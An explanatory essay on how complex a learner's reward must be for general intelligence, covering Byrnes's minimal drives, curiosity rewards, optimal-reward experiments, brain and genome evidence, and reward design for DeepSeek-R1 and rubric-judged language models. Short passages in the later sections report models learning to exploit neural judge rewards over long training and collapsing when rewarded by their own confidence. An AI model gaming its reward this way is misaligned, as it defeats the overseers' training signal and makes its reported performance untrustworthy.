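Byrnes starts from a learner that is neither ideal nor experienced. He asks what the steering subsystem, his name for the mostly inborn parts of the brain that supply its rewards, must contain for general intelligence to develop at all. He calls this minimal set Category A, and in the version he revised in January 2026 it has three tentative entries:

- a curiosity drive
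- a drive to pay attention to certain things, such as people, language and technology
- signals that help to set up the learner, for instance by sending particular rewards, error signals and settings to particular parts of it

Byrnes argues that a machine needs a curiosity drive to get started. A knowledgeable machine trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this works. An untrained machine hasn't learned this yet, and unlike AIXI it can't calculate what information is worth, so it needs a reward for exploring. Byrnes thinks programmers could probably switch the drive off later.

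The usual curiosity reward is the error in the agent's own predictions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a well-known version from 2017, which in simplified form is

curiosity reward = ‖ d(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖²

Here φ is a network that condenses what the agent sees into a short list of numbers, and d is a second network that predicts the next list from the current one and the action a. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. As d learns about a place, its errors there shrink and the agent stops getting reward there, so it moves on.

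Curiosity alone works surprisingly well as a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no other reward learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Two such agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep long rallies going. The paper partly explains these results by the fact that people design games to lead a curious player forward. Nobody designs a forest or an office that way, so curiosity may work less well there.

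Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. If a screen shows random images, the agent can never learn to predict them, so it keeps getting reward for watching. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

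The first proposed fix was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random images never become more predictable, so in theory they earn no reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a recent version. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a world where some cells were pure noise. Rewarding raw error failed completely. Rewarding the fall in error after each update did better, but it left the agent's model with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that had moved at random, because a single noisy sample can look like progress. The paper's own method, which adds a neural network as a critic, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the simple fix did. A good curiosity reward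 is therefore harder to design than its one-line formula makes it seem, but it is still a short program.

Byrnes has a different worry, which these repairs don't address. He imagines an agent that spends eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a tiny program that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells and produces endlessly intricate patterns. Another agent might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Both would keep earning rewards for learning progress, because these patterns aren't noise and the agents really are learning. This worry is his reason for the second entry on his list, which he supports with evidence that newborns' brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech.

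### People with unusual drives

Byrnes leaves every other human drive off the list, from hunger to guilt. His main evidence about social drives is that people who differ greatly in them are all generally intelligent. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science and carry out elaborate plans with little sympathy or remorse. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. A single clear case is enough, because if one person without remorse is generally intelligent, general intelligence doesn't require remorse.

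SM's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Byrnes himself places the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn. She therefore lacks part of the learner, and her inborn reward circuits may be intact. Byrnes acknowledges that the other groups probably have the same drives as everyone else, at different strengths. He says sociopaths still have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys.

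These people are like everyone else in nearly every other way. They feel hunger and pain, and most were presumably curious as children and attentive to voices. The evidence shows at most that a person can do without some social drives while keeping the rest, not that a person could do without all of them at once. Similarly, an aircraft that can fly with any one engine off may still need some of the others running. If a drive matters mainly in infancy, as Byrnes thinks curiosity might, then its absence in an adult is little evidence that the adult never needed it.

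Culture is another confounder. A child with little interest in other people still grows up among adults who talk to it, feed it and teach it, largely because of their own social drives, and it inherits language and science that sociable people built. Byrnes could fairly reply that a machine trained among people or on their writing would inherit these too. But a machine that has to develop general intelligence in an empty simulator would have no teachers or books unless someone put them there.

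## The case that the reward must be complex

People who think the reward must be complex argue from the limits of real learners. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or forgets where it has been, may do badly if it is rewarded only for reaching its goal, but may do much better if it is also rewarded for behavior that makes up for these limits. Experiments with small simulated agents support this, and some neuroscientists think evolution produced many such rewards.

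### Rewards that make up for a weak learner

The search for the best box-opening reward was an instance of the optimal reward problem, in which a designer cares about some score and looks for the reward that leads a given agent to the highest score. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the problem as a model of evolution, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) applied it to the design of artificial agents. If the candidates include the designer's own score, the best reward works at least as well as using that score as the reward, and may work much better.

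In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score goes up by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing. But the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. In the best of them, a hungry agent lost 0.04 more per step if it was thirsty too. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

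A year later, Singh and colleagues found a more extreme case. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it at every step, but the model keeps no record of where the bird has recently looked. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, birds ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate 61. The model kept predicting food where the bird had last eaten, but the next worm never appears there.

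The best reward brought the total to 409. It gave the bird 0.147 for a meal, plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Repeating an action from the previous step earns no bonus, while repeating one from ten steps ago earns about 0.89, so the bird keeps moving through the corridors. The potential-based hints that Ng and colleagues devised couldn't have produced this behavior, because they leave an agent's best policy unchanged, and under the bird's model the best policy was to wait.

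This bonus supplies a memory that the bird lacks. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the bird with a learner that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. That learner needed no bonus, and over 200,000 steps it ate about 55% more than the bird with the bonus.

Sorg and colleagues also measured how the benefit changes with the strength of the learner. This time the bird could see the worm from anywhere but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. At depth 0 it acted at random, so a better reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more it could always find a route to the worm, and the plain food reward was already the best possible. At depths in between, when the bird was too far from the worm, none of its plans earned the food reward, so it wandered. The bonus for neglected actions made it search systematically, which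 at some depths helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

The benefit has to shrink because an unlimited agent, like AIXI, already gets the highest possible score when it learns from the designer's score alone. The closer a real learner comes to that maximum, the less a better reward can raise its score. But Sorg points out that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly, so real agents will often have limits that a better reward could offset.

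These experiments show that a limited learner may need a reward that differs from its designer's goal, but they don't show that the reward must be long. The bird's bonus fits on one line of code. Two further experiments by Sorg and colleagues suggest that a short reward can work in more than one world. In one, the bird's position sensor can't distinguish the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. In the other, a fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model can't represent either obstacle correctly, and a bird rewarded only for food keeps trying to get through. A better reward adds a penalty for going where the model's predictions keep failing, and a small, fading bonus for unfamiliar actions. Sorg and colleagues rounded the best weights from the two worlds to 0.25 for food, −1 for model error and 0.05 for unfamiliarity, and used the same three numbers in both.

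| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Food reward only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Rounded three-part reward | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best agent that goes round the obstacle | 90.3 | 82.6 |

### Marblestone's hypothesis

Evolution is also a designer of limited agents. Sorg borrows an example from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and testing their judgement could kill them, so evolution gave them a fear of snakes in general.

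Marblestone extends this idea to much of the brain. He has a hunch that evolution built many different training signals. In Asterisk he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and the signals that train it. He believes AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored training signals, preferring mathematically simple ones such as the error in predicting the next word. He suggests evolution could have stored what worked for earlier generations as a curriculum.

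He cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that illustrates how the stages of such a curriculum could build on each other. In the model, two crude inborn detectors are enough to start a long sequence of learning. The first detects events in which one object sets another moving. A hand is often the cause, so the detector gives the infant labelled examples of what hands look like. The second detects faces. People tend to look towards their hands, so an infant that can recognise both hands and faces can learn to tell where someone is looking. Following another person's gaze then helps the infant to imitate them.

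Marblestone told Patel that he didn't claim to know how the brain learns so much from so little, and that evolution may have improved its architecture too.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Inborn rewards can't refer directly to things an animal has yet to learn about. For example, Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. A brain has to learn the concept of a scientist, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

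Byrnes has a theory of how the brain solves this problem. He divides the brain into the steering subsystem, which supplies inborn reactions and rewards, and a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing almost nothing. Circuits that he calls Thought Assessors connect the two. They belong to the learning subsystem, and each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. Fear of spiders could develop as follows:

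1. The superior colliculus, an inborn visual system in the brainstem, detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body.
2. Neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem trigger a flinch, which also produces a negative reward.
3. By this time the cortex has learned to recognise spiders, so its spider neurons are active just before the flinch.
4. A Thought Assessor receives input from many cortical neurons and tries to predict the flinch. It strengthens its connections from neurons that improve the prediction, including the spider neurons, and weakens the others.
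5. Later, somebody says "There's a spider on your back". The word activates the spider neurons and the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch. The steering subsystem can then react, although its own senses have detected nothing.

A very simple learning rule is enough for the fourth step. If x_i is the activity of neuron i and w_i is the strength of its connection, the prediction is p = Σ w_i x_i, and each connection changes by

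w_i ← w_i + α (f − p) x_i

where f is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose only the spider neuron is active, its connection starts at zero and α is 0.5. After three flinches the strength of the connection has gone from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. This is much simpler than anything in a brain, but the rule contains nothing about spiders or words, and the same rule would work for any other reaction.

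Byrnes proposes that people have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict signals such as goosebumps or crying. He thinks laughter starts with an inborn circuit that responds to slight signs of danger when an animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor then learns to predict laughter from increasingly abstract situations, so that eventually adults laugh at jokes.

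If Byrnes is right, a person's reward can depend on very complicated things while its inborn code stays fairly short. The genome has to encode a crude detector for skittering objects, a flinch and a general rule for learning predictions, and the learner works out the rest. An adult's subtle feelings about status or friendship are therefore weak evidence for a long inborn reward program. But evolution still had to produce each detector and reaction, and nobody knows how many there are. Marblestone considers the theory far from validated in its details.

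### Evidence from mice, flies and birds

The best evidence for a long inborn program is a mouse brain atlas that Fei Chen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They sequenced RNA from individual cells to see which genes were active, sorted the cells into types and mapped where each type occurs. Asterisk reports that a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which make up most of the steering subsystem.

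Marblestone told Patel that a brain with many special-purpose inborn circuits needs many types of cell, because two neurons probably need distinctive proteins to recognise each other and connect without learning. A learning network can instead repeat a few types, much as a programmer needs hardly any more code for an eight-layer network than for a three-layer one.

The atlas suggests that much of the brain's special-purpose design lies outside the cortex, but it doesn't show how much of that design produces rewards. The same regions control breathing, heart rate, body temperature and hormones, which need special circuits even in an animal that learns nothing. Some circuits in these regions do shape motivation. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. But mice have all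 this variety without general intelligence, so the variety can't be sufficient for it.

Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations such as whether a smell means food or harm. This is good evidence that even a small brain can use many training signals at once. But it is weak evidence that intelligence requires them, because a fly needs to find food and avoid injury however intelligent it is.

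Songbirds show that a brain can compute a sophisticated reward, one that depends on a learned memory and the social setting. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without correcting it. This reward trains a real skill, but a narrow one. The rule would also be short for a program that could already hear and had the memory, because it would only need to reward closer matches except during courtship.

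Older experiments on exploration have more to do with general intelligence. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. If these animals had only learned that exploring leads to food, their interest should have faded when exploring stopped leading to food, but it lasted. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful. Animals therefore probably evolved a reward for exploring, which could help them learn almost anything. But curiosity is already on Byrnes's short list of necessary drives, so this evidence doesn't add to the list.

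### What fits in a genome

The genome's size limits how complex inborn rewards can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so each carries 2 bits. That makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes would be right if each letter took up a whole byte.

A genome of this size can't hold a list of the brain's connections. The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion of them, so even one bit per connection would take more than 16,000 times the space available. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, evolution could pass on only compact rules for growing and training a brain.

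Rewards are a good use of the genome's limited space. Patel suggests that a reward function might take one line of Python and that evolution could have written a thousand such lines. At 50 characters each, they would take up 50 kilobytes, less than 0.01% of the genome. The lines would be longer if each had to include its own detector for spiders or faces, but the genome has plenty of room for that.

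The limit on inborn rewards must be well below 750 megabytes. Many genes do work that any cell needs, such as producing energy and recycling waste, and people share much of this machinery even with yeast. The genome must also hold instructions for the rest of the body and the learning subsystem. Marblestone didn't have an estimate of how much remains for rewards. On the other hand, the genome works only inside a living cell, which reads it and supplies much of the machinery for acting on it, so the genome's length leaves out part of the description, just as the length of a short program leaves out the long compiler it relies on.

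Marblestone also says that only a tiny number of genes account for the differences between people and chimpanzees, including those in cortex and social instincts. Getting from an ape's intelligence to a human's therefore took few new instructions. Those instructions may work only together with what apes already had, so their small number doesn't show that the whole inborn program is short.

### Rewards for a way of life

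One reply is that most of this detail suits a particular species' way of life. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that beavers might have a reward for picking up sticks, and that young squirrels pay attention to acorns. The parts of the brain that learn have largely the same structure in squirrels and people. A machine that doesn't need to store food or find a mate could presumably become intelligent without these rewards.

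This reply removes many rewards from the list, but some rewards that suit the human way of life may also matter for intelligence. For example, infants' attention to faces and voices helps them learn language and what other people know. Marblestone told Patel he leans towards the view that the mammalian cortex already had the potential for language and that social instincts made the cortex worth expanding. If he is right, some of the most distinctively human rewards played a large part in producing human intelligence. So a reward can't be left off the list just because it evolved for one species' way of life.

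### Speed or possibility

Another reply is that a rich reward only makes learning faster, as it did for the box-opening agents, which could eventually have learned from food reward alone.

Sorg varied how long agents lived in a grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm was worth 0.04 points and a fish 1 point, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. With lives of up to 25,000 steps, the agents with the best rewards lived almost entirely on worms. At 26,000 steps, learning to fish became worthwhile, and these agents' advantage over agents that learned from the designer's score rose sharply. Beyond 40,000 steps the advantage stayed at about 450 points, which suggests that both kinds of agent were by then catching fish equally fast, and that the better reward had let one kind start fishing sooner.

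More time doesn't help the bird in the corridors, because its model can't represent which corridors it has already checked. With only a food reward, it would wait in the wrong place forever. A richer reward can therefore let a learner do something it otherwise couldn't, but only if the learner has a serious defect, which an engineer could repair by giving it a memory.

Evolution could also have made learning faster without changing the reward. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of small neural networks that learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. In each generation, they trained the networks briefly, then passed on the best learners' starting weights with slight changes. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the training data to reach the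 target, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved.

This result doesn't transfer easily to brains. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks performed no better than untrained ones, and *eLife*'s editors judged the evidence incomplete. The offspring also inherited a value for every connection, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for a human brain. Evolution would have had to compress the starting weights into a much shorter set of rules. The bottleneck gives Marblestone's view some support, because a few lines of reward code take much less space than billions of starting weights.

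### What a learner already knows

One reply to Byrnes's example of how quickly people learn to drive is that earlier experience and roads built for people explain much of the speed. That reply applies to Marblestone's argument too. By 17, a learner driver has spent more than 90,000 waking hours looking at things, moving around and predicting what other people will do.

Much of this earlier learning needs no elaborate reward. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that infants learn a great deal by watching and listening before they can do much. At six months they can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Observation gives a child compact representations of what it sees and a model of what will happen next, which make trial and error much easier. Machines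 benefit similarly. One Atari-playing system that learned to condense screen images into a compact form performed as well as a system given hand-coded descriptions of the game.

Earlier experience explains how someone learns to drive quickly better than it explains how infants learn about objects, people and language, since infants have no earlier lifetime to draw on. Evolution may have helped infants by means other than reward. Dupoux and colleagues mention that babies are short-sighted and move their muscles in groups, which at first limits the detail they see and the movements they can make. They also think a learner needs a controller that decides when to watch, when to act and which data to learn from. They propose an outer search, modelled on evolution, to find both the controller and the learner's starting state. In their design, these two parts would hold much of the inborn guidance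 that Marblestone places in the training signals.

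## What trained AI systems show

The evidence so far comes mostly from small simulated agents and animals. Engineers have also built far more capable systems, and many of their training objectives are short enough to write down. An objective here means any score that training pushes up or down, whether a reward or a loss. For each system, we ask how long the objective is, where the rest of the information came from, and how general the trained system is.

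AlphaZero, the simplest case, became superhuman at a few board games with a reward that fits on one line. It learned from the rules and self-play, without any data from human games. But it could practice easily in a perfect simulator, and nobody has one for running a school or treating a patient.

### Predicting the next word

Language models learn from text instead. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training lowers a loss called the cross-entropy:

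L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

Here w_t is the token that actually appears at position t, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the sum. A probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

The loss formula contains no grammar, history or arithmetic, but a model needs all three to get the loss low. It can guess many words from grammar alone, but being able to do a sum helps it predict the next line of the working. Silver and colleagues similarly argued, using the example of collecting pebbles, that a simple objective can require many abilities in a rich environment.

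The environment in this case is an enormous amount of human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each token held only one bit of information that the model couldn't have guessed, the text would still hold about 2,500 times as much information as a human genome can. Most of it has nothing to do with how to solve problems, but the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that it included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

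This training gives a model very broad but unreliable abilities. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek then trained the same model by reinforcement learning, without showing it any more worked solutions. The new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write out its reasoning and then give a final answer. Its reward was the sum of two scores with equal weight:

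reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, the accuracy score was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the submitted program on test cases. The format score checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither score measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because models tend to find ways to exploit one over long training.

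The code for this reward is short, but it relies on an answer key. DeepSeek describes a collection of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. Each science question has four to eight options, so an answer takes at most 3 bits and the key for all 22,000 fits in about 8 kilobytes. Test cases for programs take more space, and DeepSeek had an earlier language model help write some of them. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

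The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. The reward function scores each answer, giving r_1 to r_16.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation), which compares it with the other 15.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

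On the accuracy score alone, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates with 32 questions in each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model started to check its work, try other approaches, and write "wait" more often before going back over a step. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these changes. Some of the improvement came from allowing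 longer answers, since the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

An accuracy score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the whole run supplied at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, which is less than a megabyte. A small amount of feedback can still produce great skill if the learner does enough computation, as it did with AlphaZero. But R1-Zero must have learned what a logarithm is from its pretraining text, not from the reward.

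Pretraining, the stage of learning from text, also made the reward usable. An untrained network picking tokens at random would almost never produce a right answer, so such a sparse reward would have been useless for training it. The reward worked well for the pretrained network, which already got 15.6% of the problems right.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero might have learned to solve new kinds of problems, or it might have become reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

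pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about one of them in a single attempt and about 92 in 256 attempts. Suppose that after training it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The trained model is much more useful, but it solves only 60 problems however many attempts it gets, fewer than the base model solves in 256 attempts.

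Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but their base models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

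With so many attempts, a model could guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for 25 problems that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, using perplexity, which is 2^L when L is the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could easily have written them, though this check covered only two problems.

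Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, extended the range of problems the model could solve because it acquired the stronger model's ways of reasoning.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the useful information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards and tested it on a set of 500 mathematics problems called MATH-500. An early version of the paper by Shao and colleagues gives these gains:

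| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Qwen's model often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and its answers are more often correct when it does this. Under the spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues think GRPO itself strengthens existing habits, because it limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, but it can rise from 0.9 to 1. The same rewards often did nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families, which had no such habit to strengthen.

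Leaked test questions may be another cause of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen's model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It describes the cause of the gains as unsettled.

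Leaks can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in pretraining. Two copies received the same sample answers and the same random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the earlier copy went from 2.5% to at most 9.5%, while the later one went from 13.5% to as much as 80%. Luck mattered a great deal, since the average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points. With correct rewards, two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

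A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so when training with one helps, the useful behaviour must come from the model and the prompt. Such cases are strong evidence that pretraining can leave abilities in a model that a little further training brings out, but they leave open whether a correct reward can do more.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for Yue and colleagues' result. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning only reweights the strategies that the base model already has. If every strategy either works or fails, and p is the chance that the base model picks one that works, the chance after training is

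p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

where β grows with the length of training. If e^β is 1,000, a 1% chance becomes 91%, but a chance of one in a billion becomes only one in a million, and zero stays zero. A real network, however, uses the same parameters for many problems. Practice on an easy problem can therefore make a solution to a harder one more likely, which the formula leaves out.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this in an artificial language where they could check every step. They trained a small network on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter, and made some strings too long to reduce one rule at a time. The network learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly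 into "a". On the two hardest groups of problems, it failed in all 1,024 attempts before the reward training and succeeded reliably within 16 attempts afterwards. The main result also held for a pretrained language model that simplified logic circuits.

Results from late 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding on a 14-billion-parameter model, whose score for single attempts rose by 2.1 points while its score for 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite when it trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The model reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for its starting version after 256 attempts. It solved 33 problems that the starting version couldn't, and failed only one that the starting version could solve. Yue and colleagues had suggested that tasks with several rounds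 of action might give models new experience to learn from. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested such tasks and found that the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

The difficulty of the training problems probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small networks on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that a network could solve in 128 attempts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained networks could only just solve, raised the share solved on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The networks also needed some exposure to a type of problem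 during pretraining. Reinforcement learning could build on basic examples set in a new context if they made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a model already has every skill a task requires. In *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), models that could reliably carry out each step of a task never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. A modest number of examples of how to combine the steps fixed this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at a time, chosen near the limit of what the learner could do. Over three rounds, this raised the average share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it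 by 0.5.

A short reward can therefore produce strategies that the base model almost never finds, if the learner already has the parts of those strategies and sometimes succeeds. The Abdulsalam experiment used no human text, so the parts don't have to come from people, although in large language models most of them did.

### Rewards that use trained models

R1-Zero did well on exams but was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in the same answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore made another model, DeepSeek-R1, using example conversations and a longer reward function.

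| Benchmark score | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1's reward also included the share of words in the right language and scores from two trained judges. One was trained to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, and the other to score safety, using 106,000 labelled examples. The last round of reinforcement learning added about 25 points on AlpacaEval, and most of the earlier improvement came from example answers. DeepSeek used the judges for only the final 400 updates because the model could learn to exploit them with longer use.

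Researchers have since extended this approach with rubrics, which are marking schemes for questions without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes criteria for each question, gives them weights, and labels them essential, important, optional or pitfalls. A judge model then decides which criteria an answer meets. The simplest way to combine the results is

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

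where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 6/9, or about 0.67. Partial credit gives the learner more guidance than a single mark for right or wrong.

Models now write these rubrics in bulk. *ARES* (2026) turned documents like those used in pretraining into 100,000 questions with rubrics, across ten subject areas. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search for evidence before it writes the criteria. The tasks have also become larger. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a model uses tools and files in a simulated workspace to produce documents an office might need, and a second model scores them against a rubric and reference files. Leading laboratories also use written principles. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*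 describes rewards in which one language model interprets a specification, or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and scores another model's behaviour accordingly.

The complexity of such a reward depends on whether we count the model that acts as judge. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 671 gigabytes, nearly 900 times the size of the human genome. Given the trained judge, however, the reward is only a rubric and an instruction to apply it. The shorter description matters for how hard the search is, because no outer search had to find the judge's parameters. Gradient descent found most of them by lowering a loss on text that can be written in one line.

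This is similar to Byrnes's theory of how an inborn reward can come to depend on learned concepts such as friendship. In both cases, a short rule uses something that learning has already built. But a judge's mistakes become part of the reward, and training can make a model better at exploiting them. Letting a model judge itself has worked badly over long runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that training eventually collapsed when the reward was the model's own confidence. When the reward was agreement with the model's most common answer, the reward rose sharply, but the model's performance then dropped. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trained a judge partly to match the median marks of several leading models.

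### What the human text supplied

People who favour simple rewards can point out that nobody wrote a long list of drives for these systems or searched for one. Developers used a one-line loss, then an answer key, and later added judge models trained on text and examples. Nearly all the detail came from the data, much as Silver and colleagues expected it to come from a rich environment.

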